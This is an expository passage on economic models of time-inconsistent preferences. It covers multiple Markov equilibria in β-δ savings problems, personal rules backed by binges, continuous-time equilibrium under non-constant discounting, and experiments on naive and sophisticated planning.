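
The savings problem can have a continuum of Markov equilibria. Krusell and Smith (2002) proved this in *Consumption-Savings Decisions with Quasi-Geometric Discounting* for a person with β-δ discounting and no uncertainty. In these equilibria, the amount saved is a step function of the amount brought into the period. The table gives one such function, calculated for log utility, β = 0.7, δ = 0.95 and a return of 30 percent a period.

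| Savings brought in | Savings handed on | Consumption at the lower end |
|---|---|---|
| 93.9 to 96.8 | 96.8 | 25.3 |
| 96.8 to 98.4 | 98.4 | 27.4 |
| 98.4 to 99.2 | 99.2 | 28.7 |
| 99.2 to 99.6 | 99.6 | 29.4 |
| … | … | … |
| 100 to 103.6 | 100 | 30.0 |

A person who starts with savings of 93.9 moves up one step each period, and their savings approach 100. We can see why no self departs from the rule by looking at the self that starts with 93.9 and is due to leave 96.8 to the next self.

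If the current self hands on slightly more, the next self will still save 98.4 and consume the whole addition, including interest. Each extra unit handed on lowers the current self's utility by 1/25.3 = 0.040 through its own consumption and raises it by only 0.665 × 1.3/27.4 = 0.032 through the next self's.

If the current self hands on slightly less than 96.8, the next self falls to the step below, saving 96.8 instead of 98.4 and consuming 29.0 instead of 27.4. The rule makes the next self indifferent between these two choices because it gains 0.057 from the extra consumption, and the later loss of 0.081, multiplied by β, is also 0.057. For the current self, β does not shrink the loss relative to the gain, so V falls abruptly by 0.024, and the current self prefers to hand on exactly 96.8. The steps therefore persist because successive selves disagree about saving.

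The indifference conditions determine each step from the one before, so a different starting point gives a different set of steps, even if savings approach the same final level. The final level can also vary, because Krusell and Smith's construction works for any level of savings at which the gross return is between 1 + (1 − δ)/(βδ) and 1/(βδ), here between 1.075 and 1.504. With a higher return, a self would gain by saving more than the step requires, and with a lower one, the steps would not shrink toward the final level. When the return is the same at all levels, any amount of savings can be the final one. The range shrinks to the single point 1/δ as β approaches 1.

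The lower limit is also the return above which wealth grows under the log rule. At a return of 30 percent, someone who always spends 7.0 percent of their wealth increases their savings by 21 percent each period. If someone with the same preferences follows the step rule, their savings stop growing at 100. But Krusell and Smith prove their theorem only for a range of savings around the final level. A person who could move outside that range might do so, depending on what later selves would do there.

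Cao and Werning (2018) gave conditions under which the direction of saving is the same at every wealth level and in every Markov equilibrium. The person saves if interest exceeds a threshold that depends only on β and δ, and runs wealth down otherwise. Where those conditions hold and interest is above the threshold, the step rule in the table can't be part of an equilibrium for all wealth levels, because under it a person with 103 reduces their savings to 100. They also found that several equilibria can exist under these conditions, so their prediction about direction doesn't require the equilibrium to be unique.

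Even excluding rules with jumps can leave more than one equilibrium. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) finds multiple equilibria in a growth model without discontinuous saving rules. One reason is that the generalized Euler equation contains the slope of the next self's spending rule, which makes it a differential equation. Such equations usually have a family of solutions unless a further condition selects one. The paper credits Harris and Laibson with a uniqueness result for their model with random income when β is close enough to 1.

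### Rules that depend on past conduct

If selves respond to what earlier selves did, and not only to their current wealth, they may be able to save more. Take the log case again, with an equilibrium fraction of 7.0 percent, and suppose the person adopts this rule:

- Spend 5 percent of wealth each year, as someone without present bias would.
- If the previous self broke the rule, spend 8 percent this year instead. The next self then returns to 5 percent.

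A self that fails to spend the 8 percent when it is due also breaks the rule, so the next self has to spend 8 percent.

A self that is due to spend 5 percent would most like to spend 7.0 percent. Doing so would raise its payoff by 0.053 if its successors still spent 5 percent, but the next self would respond by spending more, which would lower the first self's payoff by 0.093, so the first self keeps to the rule. A self that is due to spend 8 percent gets a payoff 0.043 higher than it would from spending 5 percent, even if its successors would ignore the change. The rule is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and the person spends 5 percent every year without any outside commitment.

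In *Poverty and Self-Control*, Bernheim, Ray and Yeltekin (2012) use equilibria of this kind to model personal rules. They take the idea from the psychologist George Ainslie, who argued that people keep such rules by treating one lapse as a sign of many to come. Their model has β-δ discounting, power utility and a limit on borrowing, and they study all its subgame-perfect equilibria. They show that the harshest credible response to a lapse is a single binge, after which the person returns to the best equilibrium path, or close to it.

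The binge comes first because of β. The self that binges gives its own consumption full weight, but the self that lapsed discounts it by β because it lies in the future. So if the bingeing self is indifferent between two continuations, the self that lapsed is worse off under the one in which the bingeing self consumes more.

### Whether such rules are credible

A common objection to punishments is that the person would rather forgive the lapse and start again. That objection applies to a simpler threat, spending 7.0 percent forever after any lapse. This threat can support any constant spending fraction from about 3.6 to 7.0 percent, but once it takes effect, every self would prefer to return to 5 percent. Bernheim and colleagues argue that the punishments they propose are "reasonably immune to renegotiation" because the self that carries one out enjoys a binge and expects its successors to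 show restraint.

In the log example, this is true of a mild binge but not of a severe one. A self that is due to spend half its wealth would comply, since otherwise the next self would spend half, but it would much prefer that everyone ignore the lapse and return to 5 percent immediately. The binge must be large enough to deter a lapse but small enough that the bingeing self prefers it to that immediate return, which limits one-time spending to between about 7.2 and 9.4 percent of wealth.

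Another difficulty is that today's self would most like to spend 7.0 percent itself and have the rule begin next year. This plan is also an equilibrium, and it gives today's self exactly what it could achieve by precommitment. But next year's self will have the same wish. If each self can choose the equilibrium again, the rule never begins and the person spends 7.0 percent every year. A personal rule therefore works only if each self regards it as already in force. This kind of reconsideration led Asheim to regard subgame perfection as too weak a test for one person's plan.

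### Poverty and self-control

Without a borrowing limit, power utility makes the problem the same at every level of wealth, so a rule that works for a rich person works equally well for a poor one. Bernheim and colleagues add a limit on how much people can borrow against future income. Someone close to the limit can't binge much, so the consequences of a lapse are mild and may be too weak a threat to support saving.

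They prove that if the ability to save depends on wealth at all, then wealth that starts below some level falls to the borrowing limit in every equilibrium, and for wealth that starts above some higher level there is an equilibrium in which it grows without bound. The proof is difficult because punishments do not steadily become harsher as wealth rises. In their computed examples, the worst equilibrium sometimes improves abruptly as wealth rises. They do not prove that a single threshold separates those who can save from those who can't, although their simulations suggest that one does.

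In this model, a one-time grant can raise a person's wealth to a level where they can keep saving unaided. Easier credit lets some people start saving at lower wealth, because it makes the consequences of a lapse worse, but those who still fail to save fall further into debt. A locked savings account may weaken self-control, because it protects part of the person's wealth from a binge and so makes lapses less serious. Someone who wants to save slightly more than the account can hold may therefore avoid it. These results depend on people treating a lapse as the trigger for a binge, which the model assumes is possible but does not show to be common.

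### Proofs that an equilibrium exists

Several of the problems above have too many equilibria, but others might have none. Balbus and colleagues proved that the β-δ savings problem has a Markov equilibrium, even without uncertainty, if utility is continuous, increasing and strictly concave and wealth is bounded above. The theorem also covers unbounded wealth if utility does not grow too fast relative to δ. They say it extends earlier theorems that needed a particular utility function, random shocks or a low interest rate.

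For any fixed saving rule, the update is a contraction, so the solver can find V by repeating it. The current self's best reply to that rule is another saving rule, which varies continuously with the first. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that at least one rule is its own best reply. A simple case of such a theorem is that a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side must meet the diagonal. The theorem does not establish how many rules are their own best replies, and repeatedly taking best replies need not lead to one.

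In the equilibrium they construct, saving never falls as wealth rises, but it may jump. A present-biased self breaks ties by saving more, as under Strotz's rule. The proof relies on this tie-breaking for the same reason as in the four-period savings example.

With more general weights, an earlier self may have no best choice however its successor breaks a tie, and Balbus and colleagues note that some problems have no Markov equilibrium. They ensure that one exists by assuming enough randomness that no single level of next period's wealth has a positive probability. They also approximate hyperbolic weights with simpler ones, for which the discount rate becomes constant after n periods of delay. As n grows, any limit of the equilibria for the simpler weights is an equilibrium for the hyperbolic ones. The weights must have a finite sum, which excludes 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

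These theorems do not cover all-or-nothing choices such as the repair, which has no stationary equilibrium unless the selves randomize. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives an existence theorem for such choices. It assumes that each option's appeal varies randomly from period to period, so the repair feels easier in some years than in others. The probability of each choice then changes smoothly with what the person expects later selves to do, and a fixed-point theorem again applies. The equilibrium need not be unique. The paper also points out that an earlier claim that such models have an equilibrium relied on a theorem that did not cover them.

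### Choosing one equilibrium

A planner who finds several equilibria needs a reason to prefer one. The main options can give different answers even in simple cases.

| Way of choosing | Tree example | Log savings | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant last period, nothing of value left after it | Fell | Spend 7.0% | The selves reason back from an end that may never come |
| Distant last period, with a payment of 200 for a standing tree | Keep | – | The modeler already knows how selves beyond that date will behave |
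| Fixed fraction of wealth | – | Spend 7.0% | Selves expect a simple rule and ignore past conduct |
| Personal rule with a mild binge after lapses | Keep | Spend 5% | Every self regards the rule as already in force |
| Equilibrium that every self prefers | Keep | – | One exists, and the selves can come to expect it |

Random shocks sometimes reduce the number of equilibria, and with enough noise, shrinking the periods toward zero can leave only one. But in the tree example, both equilibria remain under small shocks that make the timber worth a random amount between 95 and 105, because keeping the tree for one more year is worth about 76.5 or 143, depending on what later selves will do.

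The facts of the problem sometimes determine which equilibrium to choose. If the tree's owner has a lease that ends in 40 years, the plan should account for that last period. If the lease has no end, there is no last period to justify felling, and the planner can recommend the equilibrium in which the tree is kept, since every self prefers it.

The savings problem is harder because today's self always gains by letting the personal rule start tomorrow. A planner can still recommend spending 5 percent, but should also report that someone who does not believe in the rule can do no better than spend 7.0 percent. For that person, a device that binds later selves to 5 percent is worth paying for.

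## Decisions in continuous time

A modeler who divides time into periods must decide how long each self is in control. Strotz avoided this choice by using continuous time, where consumption is a rate per year that can change at any moment and each self controls only an instant. But consumption in a single instant has no effect on a person's savings, so it is harder to say what each self decides. Strotz's answer was faulty, and economists did not find a general replacement until the 2000s.

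### Strotz's tangent formula

In continuous time, the discount rate at delay s is r(s) = −D′(s)/D(s), the proportional rate at which the discount function D(s) falls as the delay grows. If the rate is a constant ρ, D(s) is the exponential function e^(−ρs).

Strotz concluded that someone who can't precommit should replace their true discount function with the exponential one that has the same slope at zero delay, e^(−r(0)·s), and follow the best plan under that. The plan then depends only on how steeply the true discount function falls at zero delay.

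To derive this, he let the self at date t control consumption during a short interval and held consumption before and after it fixed. This fixes total consumption in the interval, so the self can only choose when to consume it. The self does best when one more unit of consumption would add the same discounted utility at every moment in the interval, so u′(c) must rise at the rate r(0). If every self does this, u′(c) rises at that rate at all dates, just as in the best plan of a person with the constant discount rate r(0).

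In a footnote, Strotz defended the step by arguing that all deliberate action involves precommitment over successive short intervals. In discrete time, this corresponds to his alternative reading, in which a self decides for two periods at once. He thought letting each self choose only its own period's consumption would be "more complex and less fruitful in its implications", but later economists adopted this version.

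### Pollak's correction

Pollak objected in 1968 that a self also decides how much to leave to its successors. Encarnacion's *A Simple Solution to the Strotz Consistency Problem* describes the alternative Pollak proposed. The person reconsiders the plan at a fixed number of dates. The solver works backward from the last date, as in the discrete procedure, and then lets the number of dates grow without limit. With log utility, the resulting path is the same as the naive path, as in discrete time, and differs from Strotz's.

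Suppose a person with log utility has a stock of 100 to consume over ten years, earns no interest and has the discount function 1/(1 + s), where s is the delay in years. The discount rate is 100 percent a year at zero delay, 50 percent at a delay of one year and 10 percent at a delay of nine.

Under Strotz's formula, the person acts as if the discount rate were always 100 percent. Consumption falls at that rate from a starting level of 100/(1 − e^(−10)), or about 100 a year. In the corrected solution, each self sets consumption equal to its stock divided by the total weight it puts on the remaining time, which is the area under the discount function. Over ten years this area is ln 11 = 2.40, so consumption starts at 100/ln 11, or about 41.7 a year.

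| Years from the start | Strotz's formula | Corrected solution | Precommitted plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| 1 | 36.8 | 28.4 | 20.9 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.2 | 3.8 |

The first self would depart from Strotz's plan at once by consuming less, even if it expected all later selves to follow his formula. Under the plan it consumes at a rate of 100 a year, so with log utility an extra unit consumed now is worth 1/100 = 0.010 to it. An extra unit left to later selves is worth 2.40/100 = 0.024 to it, whatever fractions of the stock they spend.

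The error can be far larger with a steeper discount function. The hyperbolic function in Laibson's graph, with α = 100,000 and γ = 5,000, has a discount rate of 5,000 per period at zero delay. If a period is a year, the person would consume half the stock in about 73 minutes under Strotz's formula. The area under that function over ten years is 5.3, so in the corrected solution the person initially consumes the stock at a rate of 19 percent a year.

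Tyson calls Strotz's analysis of the sophisticated agent "defective", and *Consumption and Portfolio Rules for Time-Inconsistent Investors* (Marín-Solano and Navas, 2009) credits Pollak with the right solution. Encarnacion, however, thought Strotz was right to replace the true discount function with an exponential one but chose the wrong rate. He proposed the rate that gives both functions the same area under the curve. In the example this is 41 percent a year, so consumption again starts at 41.7. After one year, the person would have 65.8 left. The plan would have them consume at a rate of 27.7, but by their true weights they would choose 28.6. The plan is consistent only if the person really adopts the new discount function, which would remove the conflict between selves.

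### Equilibrium when each self controls an instant

Ekeland and Lazrak (2006), in *Being serious about non-commitment*, define an equilibrium for this setting by letting each self control a short interval of time, then shrinking that interval toward zero. They compare the selves to traders in a very large market, where no single trader can affect the price but a small group can affect it slightly.

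Suppose that a rule g(x, t) gives consumption for every stock and date, and that everyone expects later selves to follow it. The self at t can consume at some other rate c for a time ε, after which its successors return to the rule. To a close approximation, its payoff is

P₀ + ε·P₁(c)

where P₀ is what it gets by following the rule. The rule is an equilibrium if, at every date and for every stock, c = g(x, t) makes P₁ as large as possible. No self can then gain from a brief deviation, apart from amounts that shrink faster than ε.

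Later selves apply the rule to whatever stock they inherit, so their consumption responds to the deviation. In Strotz's derivation it could not.

### The modified Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation

The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation is the continuous-time version of ordinary dynamic programming. To adapt it to non-constant discounting, let the stock x grow at the rate f(x) − c, and let W(x, t) be the value the self at time t puts on the stock using its own discount weights. W_t and W_x are the slopes of W with respect to time and the stock.

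1. By consuming at the rate c for a time ε, the self gets u(c)·ε and hands on x + [f(x) − c]·ε.
2. The self at t + ε values this stock at about W + ε·[W_t + W_x·(f(x) − c)].
3. The self at t values it less, because every later date is further away by ε. This lowers the weight at delay τ by r(τ)·D(τ)·ε. Altogether, the value is lower by ε·M, where M is the integral of r(τ)·D(τ)·u(t + τ) over all later delays.
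4. With the best c, the total must equal W(x, t). Canceling W and dividing by ε gives

M − W_t = the highest value of u(c) + W_x·(f(x) − c).

If the discount rate is a constant ρ, then M = ρ·W and this is the ordinary equation. Otherwise we can choose a reference rate r̄ and split M into r̄·W + K, where

K(x, t) = the integral of [r(τ) − r̄]·D(τ)·u(t + τ) over all later delays τ.

Karp's *Non-constant discounting in continuous time* (2007) derived the equation as the limit of a discrete-time problem with shrinking periods, and used the long-run discount rate as r̄. Marín-Solano and Navas extended the equation to uncertain returns and used the discount rate for the final date as r̄. Ekeland and Lazrak derived an equivalent equation from their definition of equilibrium.

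K is needed because a single rate r̄ understates how quickly the person discounts the near future. Karp shows that the equilibrium satisfies the first-order conditions of a person who discounts at the low long-run rate but loses K(x) units of utility at every moment. If utility is positive and rises with wealth, K also rises with wealth, which makes saving less attractive. The current self treats K as given because the behavior of later selves determines it. The choice of c therefore still satisfies u′(c) = W_x, and K affects it only by changing W.

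K is zero if the discount rate is constant. Marín-Solano and Navas point out that K is also zero for any discount function if the person cares only about a payoff on one fixed final date, such as the value of a retirement fund, because all selves then want to maximize the same payoff. If the person can also choose the final date, the conflict generally returns.

For the ten-year example, we can guess that W is A(t)·ln x plus a term without x. Then W_x = A/x, so the person consumes x/A. Each later consumption rate is proportional to x, so the coefficient of ln x in M is the integral of r(τ)·D(τ), which is 1 − D(10 − t). The coefficient in W_t is A′(t), and on the right-hand side of the equation it is 1, because ln x appears only in u(c). Matching coefficients gives 1 − D(10 − t) − A′(t) = 1, so A′(t) = −D(10 − t). Since A(10) = 0, A(t) is the integral of D from 0 to 10 − t, and A(0) = ln 11.

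Such guesses rarely work outside simple cases. K is non-local. Its value at one stock depends on utility along the entire path starting there, and that path depends on the rule the solver is trying to find. Ekeland and Lazrak could state only that, under strong smoothness assumptions, a solution exists close to the final date.

The equation is easier to solve if the discount function is a mixture of two exponentials, such as 0.7·e^(−0.05s) + 0.3·e^(−s). Its discount rate starts at 33.5 percent a year and falls toward 5 percent. With r̄ = 5 percent, K is 0.3 × 0.95 times the utility of the future path, discounted at 100 percent a year. Karp shows that K then satisfies an ordinary differential equation, which leaves two linked equations to solve and no integral over the future.

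The area under this discount function is 14.3, so a person who discounts this way, with log utility and no last period, spends 1/14.3 = 7.0 percent of their wealth a year. As in discrete time, the interest rate doesn't affect this fraction. Strotz's formula would give 33.5 percent.

Continuous time does not by itself make the equilibrium unique. Karp studied a stock whose return falls as the stock grows, such as a fishery or a nation's capital. As with the generalized Euler equation, the equilibrium conditions don't determine how later selves would respond to a larger stock, so he found a continuum of candidate equilibria, each with a different long-run stock. With the mixture above, the return on one more unit of the long-run stock can be anywhere between 7.0 and 33.5 percent. The range excludes 33.5 percent itself, which is the return Strotz's formula would give.

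Moving from one candidate to another with a slightly larger long-run stock makes every self better off, at least when the stock is close to its long-run level. But no candidate is best, because 7.0 percent is excluded too. Karp calls these solutions candidates because he derived them only from necessary conditions. Some of the rules may also be defined only for a limited range of stocks, and requiring each rule to cover every stock level would probably eliminate many of them.

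### The instantaneous-gratification model

Harris and Laibson found a version of the problem that has only one equilibrium. In their model, each self's present lasts for a random length of time, and then the next self takes control. Each self discounts at a constant rate ρ and also multiplies the value of everything after its own present by β. Harris and Laibson then let the average length of the present shrink to zero.

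In this limit a self's own consumption lasts no time at all, so it values its wealth at W = β·V, where V is the valuation that leaves out β. The person has wealth x and labor income y, and cannot borrow. Apart from a term for the randomness of returns, which average μ a year, the equations are

ρ·V = u(c) + V_x·(μx + y − c)

u′(c) = β·V_x

The first line is the ordinary equation for someone with a constant discount rate, and present bias appears only in the second line. The equations contain no integral over the future because the only conflict is between this instant and everything after it. As the present shrinks, K approaches (1 − β)·u(c), which depends only on current consumption.

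To prove uniqueness, Harris and Laibson construct a hypothetical person who has no present bias but has a lower utility function, and whose V satisfies the same equation. That person solves an ordinary optimization problem, which can have only one value function, so the present-biased person also has only one. For example, with log utility, β = 0.7, ρ = 5 percent and no labor income, the present-biased person spends 7.1 percent of their wealth a year. The hypothetical person spends 5 percent but gets 0.072 fewer units of utility per year from any given rate of consumption, so V is the same for both.

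The proof requires 1 − β to be less than θ, the curvature of power utility. Suppose ρ is 5 percent and the person earns a safe return of 5 percent. Without present bias, they would spend 5 percent of their wealth a year for any θ. With β = 0.7, they spend 5.9 percent when θ = 2, 7.1 percent when θ = 1, 12.5 percent when θ = 0.5 and 35 percent when θ = 0.35. As θ falls toward 0.3, the rate rises without limit. Below 0.3, each self spends all its wealth in an instant, and the person lives on labor income from then on.

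The result also covers only stationary Markov equilibria, so it does not exclude personal rules backed by the threat of a binge. When the present has a positive length, some utility functions, including log utility, allow an equilibrium in which no self ever consumes. If all later selves will consume nothing, the current self has no reason to consume either, because the outcome is infinitely bad whatever it does. Harris and Laibson set such cases aside as contrary to common sense.

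Spending changes continuously with wealth in this model, except possibly at zero wealth. This depends on random returns, which smooth out kinks in V. Without random returns, V is still unique, but when the return is between ρ and ρ/β and the person has labor income, V has a kink where its slope jumps up. Because u′(c) equals β·V_x, spending must drop as wealth rises past the kink.

If the average return is low, spending also drops at the moment the person runs out of wealth. They can spend at any rate while they have some wealth left, but once it is gone they can't spend more than they earn. With log utility and β = 0.7, the equations imply that they spend at about 2.1 times their labor income just before their wealth runs out. Someone with a constant discount rate would instead reduce their spending gradually.

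At intermediate returns, spending may also fall smoothly as wealth rises over some range. Harris and Laibson regard this as an artifact of giving the person only one asset, since it disappears once the person can also buy or sell a bond.

They also tested how short the present must be for the limit to be a good approximation. For a person with log utility, β = 2/3, ρ = 5 percent and no labor income, spending is 7.50 percent of wealth in the limit, 7.48 percent if the present lasts a month on average and 7.33 percent if it lasts a year. With θ = 0.5, the figures are 14.2, 14.0 and 12.3 percent. In these cases each self spends a fixed fraction of its wealth. When bankruptcy was possible and spending was irregular, Laibson and Maxted needed periods of about two weeks for a good approximation.

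### What the first-order definition misses

Under Ekeland and Lazrak's definition, gains that shrink faster than the deviation's length ε don't count, so a self may still be able to gain a little by deviating. *Strong and Weak Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time* (2018) calls equilibria under this definition weak. In a strong equilibrium, any given deviation brings no gain at all if it is short enough.

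In the corrected solution to the ten-year example, consumption at first falls at a rate of 38 percent a year. If the first self controlled a short interval of ε years, it would prefer consumption within that interval to fall at a rate of 100 percent a year, which is Strotz's condition. However short the interval, it could gain by moving some consumption to the start, but only by about 0.016·ε³ units of utility, or 0.00001 if it controlled a month. By contrast, a first self due to follow Strotz's formula could gain about 0.52·ε by consuming 41.7 instead of 100. Strotz's formula therefore meets a condition that hardly affects utility but leaves far too little to later selves.

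The weakness of the definition is harmless in this case, but in other problems the neglected gains may be too large to ignore for a self that controls a day or a week. Nor can we always require a strong equilibrium instead. The survey *Who Are I* (2021) reports that He and Jiang found problems with no strong equilibrium and proposed an intermediate notion, the regular equilibrium, which exists in the three problems they examined.

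*Here, there and everywhere* (2026) notes that several definitions of equilibrium remain in use. They differ in how they measure deviations and in whether later selves' actions are fixed in advance or respond to the state. In the consumption problem, fixing later consumption in advance gives Strotz's formula again, so the choice between fixed and responsive actions can matter far more than the choice between weak and strong equilibria.

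### General results

*Me, myself and I* (Hernández and Possamaï, 2021) develops a theory that also covers problems where the past matters in ways the current state doesn't capture. Using a stricter definition of equilibrium, it derives an infinite system of linked equations, one for each date from which a self might judge the future. Every equilibrium solves the system, and every suitable solution gives an equilibrium. Earlier work had mostly proved only the second result, which lets a solver confirm a candidate but not rule out others. The paper also proves that there is exactly one equilibrium if the person's actions don't affect how random the state is. This covers someone who decides how much to spend, but not an investor who also chooses how much risk to take.

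Proving that a smooth solution exists is still the main difficulty. *Equilibrium under Time-Inconsistency* (2026) avoids it by letting each self randomize over its actions and adding a small reward for doing so, which prevents abrupt changes in behavior. It then shows that an equilibrium remains in the limit as the reward shrinks to zero. The selves may still randomize in that equilibrium, so the result does not guarantee a plan with a definite action at every moment.

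*Equilibria for Time-inconsistent Regular-singular Control Problems with Non-exponential Discount* (2026) extends the modified equation to problems where a person can also act in bursts, for example by intervening just enough to keep a stock from crossing a threshold. It solves one such problem explicitly and confirms that the solution is an equilibrium.

For problems with no last period, *A Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Optimal Control Problem in an Infinite Time Horizon* (2025) constructs an equilibrium under a condition that it describes as reasonable for most people. The construction needs randomness that never disappears, whatever the state. It is still an open question whether the construction can be extended to problems without such randomness, and whether the equilibrium equation always has exactly one solution over the whole horizon.

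## When to use the sophisticated solution, and how good its outcome is

Economists use the sophisticated solution to predict what people will do, and an adviser can use it to recommend what they should do. The prediction is right only if people foresee their own changes of mind. The recommendation can help people who don't foresee these changes, but following it sometimes leaves every self worse off than another plan would.

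### Experiments on how people plan

Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, tried to identify how each of 50 students at the University of York made plans. Besides naive and sophisticated agents, they looked for resolute ones, who choose the best plan at the start and follow it even if they later prefer something else.

The conflict in this experiment came from risk, not discounting. Many people prefer £30 for certain to an 80 percent chance of £50, but prefer a 20 percent chance of £50 to a 25 percent chance of £30. The second choice is the same as the first, except that each chance of winning is a quarter as large.

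Suppose someone with these preferences can take a safe option that pays £31 with a probability of 25 percent and £1 otherwise. The alternative gives them a 25 percent chance of reaching a second decision, between £30 for certain and an 80 percent chance of £50, and pays nothing otherwise. If they like a 20 percent chance of £50 best, the three types behave as follows:

- A naive agent takes the alternative and plans to gamble, but on reaching the second decision takes the £30. With the same luck, the safe option would have paid £1 more.
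- A sophisticated agent foresees this and takes the safe option.
- A resolute agent takes the alternative and gambles as planned.

Each student made choices in 12 problems and also bid for the chance to play each one. The bids help separate the types because a sophisticated agent values a problem by what they will actually do in it, while the other types value it by what they plan to do. Hey and Lotito then estimated which type best fitted each student's 24 answers.

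Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, used a simpler task with 71 students in Rome. In each of 27 problems, the student divided €40 between two outcomes. Chance selected one of them, and the student then divided the money placed on it between two further outcomes, one of which would pay. Hey and Panaccione also added a myopic type, who treats each decision as if it were the last.

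| Participants | Number | Naive | Resolute | Sophisticated | Myopic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hey and Lotito, all | 50 | 25 | 20 | 5 | – |
| Hey and Lotito, clear potential for conflict | 28 | 15 | 12 | 1 | – |
| Hey and Panaccione, all | 71 | 9 | 39 | 16 | 7 |
| Hey and Panaccione, clear potential for conflict | 35 | 2 | 24 | 7 | 2 |

The second and fourth rows leave out students who may simply weight each outcome's utility by its probability. People who do this never change their minds in these problems, so the types don't differ for them.

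Sophisticated agents are a minority in both studies, but the classification is uncertain. For 35 of the 71 students in Rome, no type fitted significantly better than all the others. In simulations, the method classified every resolute agent correctly, but it also classified 12 percent of myopic agents as resolute.

The number of resolute students surprised the researchers. Hey and Lotito suggest that having to think about each set of problems for 15 minutes may have helped students form a strategy and stick to it. Hey and Panaccione saw nothing in their own software that encouraged resolute choice.

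Other tasks have produced different results. Georgalos (2016) ran a portfolio experiment in which participants didn't know the exact probabilities. Most of those whose choices were affected by this uncertainty were sophisticated, and only a few were naive or resolute. In *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, Caferra, Hey and colleagues adapted the Rome experiment to unknown probabilities and found slightly more myopic behavior when no money was at stake.

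These experiments show that not everyone is sophisticated, but they don't measure how common sophistication is among people with present bias, since a student who keeps to a betting plan for a minute may still put off unpleasant work next week.

### Predicting one's own present bias

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, studied the conflict that discounting creates. Over seven weeks, 100 participants chose how many tedious transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. They also predicted how many they would choose when the work was immediate. They chose 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks when the work was immediate, which implies a β of 0.83.

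Participants largely failed to predict this. Estimates in an earlier version of the paper implied that they understood only 9 to 18 percent of their present bias. Someone with a β of 0.83 who understands 18 percent of the bias expects to have a β of about 0.97.

People may procrastinate not only because of present bias but also because they overestimate how much free time they will have. A consistent plan based on the same forecasts would repeat that error. Some experiments have found that people finish unpleasant work early, which the β-δ model can match only with a β above 1.

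O'Donoghue and Rabin call a person partially naive if they foresee some but not all of their present bias. The model adds a parameter β̂, which is the β that the person expects their later selves to have. It equals β for a sophisticated agent and 1 for a naive one. The solver uses β̂ only to predict later choices.

In the report example, the immediate cost of writing is 3, 5, 8 or 13, depending on the week, and β is 0.5. Changing β̂ gives these results:

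| Expected β̂ | What the week-1 self expects if it waits | When the person writes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.385 | writing in week 4 | week 1 | 3 |
| 0.385 to 0.615 | writing in week 2 | week 2 | 5 |
| 0.615 to 0.625 | writing in week 3 | week 1 | 3 |
| above 0.625 | writing in week 2 | week 4 | 13 |

A person with β̂ = 0.65 understands 70 percent of their bias but acts exactly like a fully naive person. In week 2 they wrongly expect to write in week 3, but then put it off again. If β̂ is between 0.615 and 0.625, a mistaken prediction happens to make the person write at once. Partial naivety therefore doesn't always lead to behavior between the fully naive and the sophisticated.

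Tyson complained in 2007 that applied economists had made sophistication their standard assumption with little argument. In *Golden Eggs*, Laibson had called it standard practice to model a consumer as a sequence of selves playing a game, citing Pollak, Peleg and Yaari, and Goldman. As Tyson points out, those authors were correcting Strotz's analysis of the sophisticated agent, and they did not ask whether real consumers behave like one.

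As evidence of sophistication, Laibson did point out that people hold much of their wealth in assets that are hard to spend on impulse, such as houses and pensions. Tyson replies that people have other reasons to buy a house, and that employers and governments may design pension plans to steer people who have no wish to bind themselves. He expects a satisfactory account to combine the assumptions of sophistication and naivety. If Choukhmane is right, practice has since changed, and most applications now assume that people are naive.

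### A plan that every self would reject

Even when people predict their own behavior correctly, the consistent plan may be poor. With log utility and discount weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the sophisticated agent divides a stock of 100 into 50, 33.3 and 16.7. Moving one unit from the first date to the last would make all three selves better off. The table gives each self's change in utility from its own date onward, calculated with its own weights.

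| Consumption | First self | Middle self | Last self |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 33.3, 16.7 (consistent plan) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 49, 33.3, 17.7 | +0.009 | +0.029 | +0.058 |
| 44.4, 33.3, 22.2 | +0.026 | +0.144 | +0.288 |
| 49, 34, 17 | −0.0004 | +0.030 | +0.020 |
| 50, 25, 25 (precommitted plan) | +0.059 | −0.085 | +0.405 |

The first self can't achieve the improvement by saving one more unit. The middle self would spend two thirds of it, so spending at the three dates would be 49, 34 and 17, and the first self would be slightly worse off than before. The extra saving benefits the first self only if enough of it reaches the last date.

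The precommitted plan doesn't make every self better off either. It is best for the first self, but it takes 8.3 units from the middle self, who doesn't value the larger amount at the last date enough to make up for the loss. So whether to recommend the commitment depends on whose preferences the adviser serves. By contrast, an arrangement that produced 44.4, 33.3 and 22.2 would benefit all three selves.

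Kodritsch (2013), in *Essays on Bargaining Theory and Welfare when Preferences are Time-Inconsistent*, uses Pareto efficiency to study when this kind of waste can occur. Economists normally apply this criterion to different people, but it can also be applied to selves. A plan is then inefficient if another feasible plan is at least as good for every self and better for at least one.

The consistent plan is also inefficient in the movie-coupon example. The sophisticated agent sees the mediocre movie in week 1, worth 3. Waiting for the Depp movie would be worth 6.5 to each of the first three selves and 13 to the last. The later selves get nothing from a coupon already used, so all four selves prefer the Depp movie to the consistent plan. The week-3 self would not wait for it, but only because it prefers the great movie to both.

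Kodritsch shows that a condition from Hammond (1976), called essential consistency, rules out such waste in problems with a last period and no ties. The condition requires that if a later self would choose B over C, and today's self prefers A to B, then today's self also prefers A to C. The coupon example violates this condition because the week-2 self would choose week 2 over week 3, while the week-1 self ranks week 3 first, week 1 second and week 2 last.

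The proof compares the consistent plan with any other plan and finds the first self whose action would differ. Under essential consistency, that self prefers the consistent plan, so the other plan can't be at least as good for every self. Essential consistency is sufficient for efficiency but not necessary. For example, if we add a self at the start who most wants to act at once, the consistent plan is efficient regardless of what conflicts would have followed.

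### Efficiency between people

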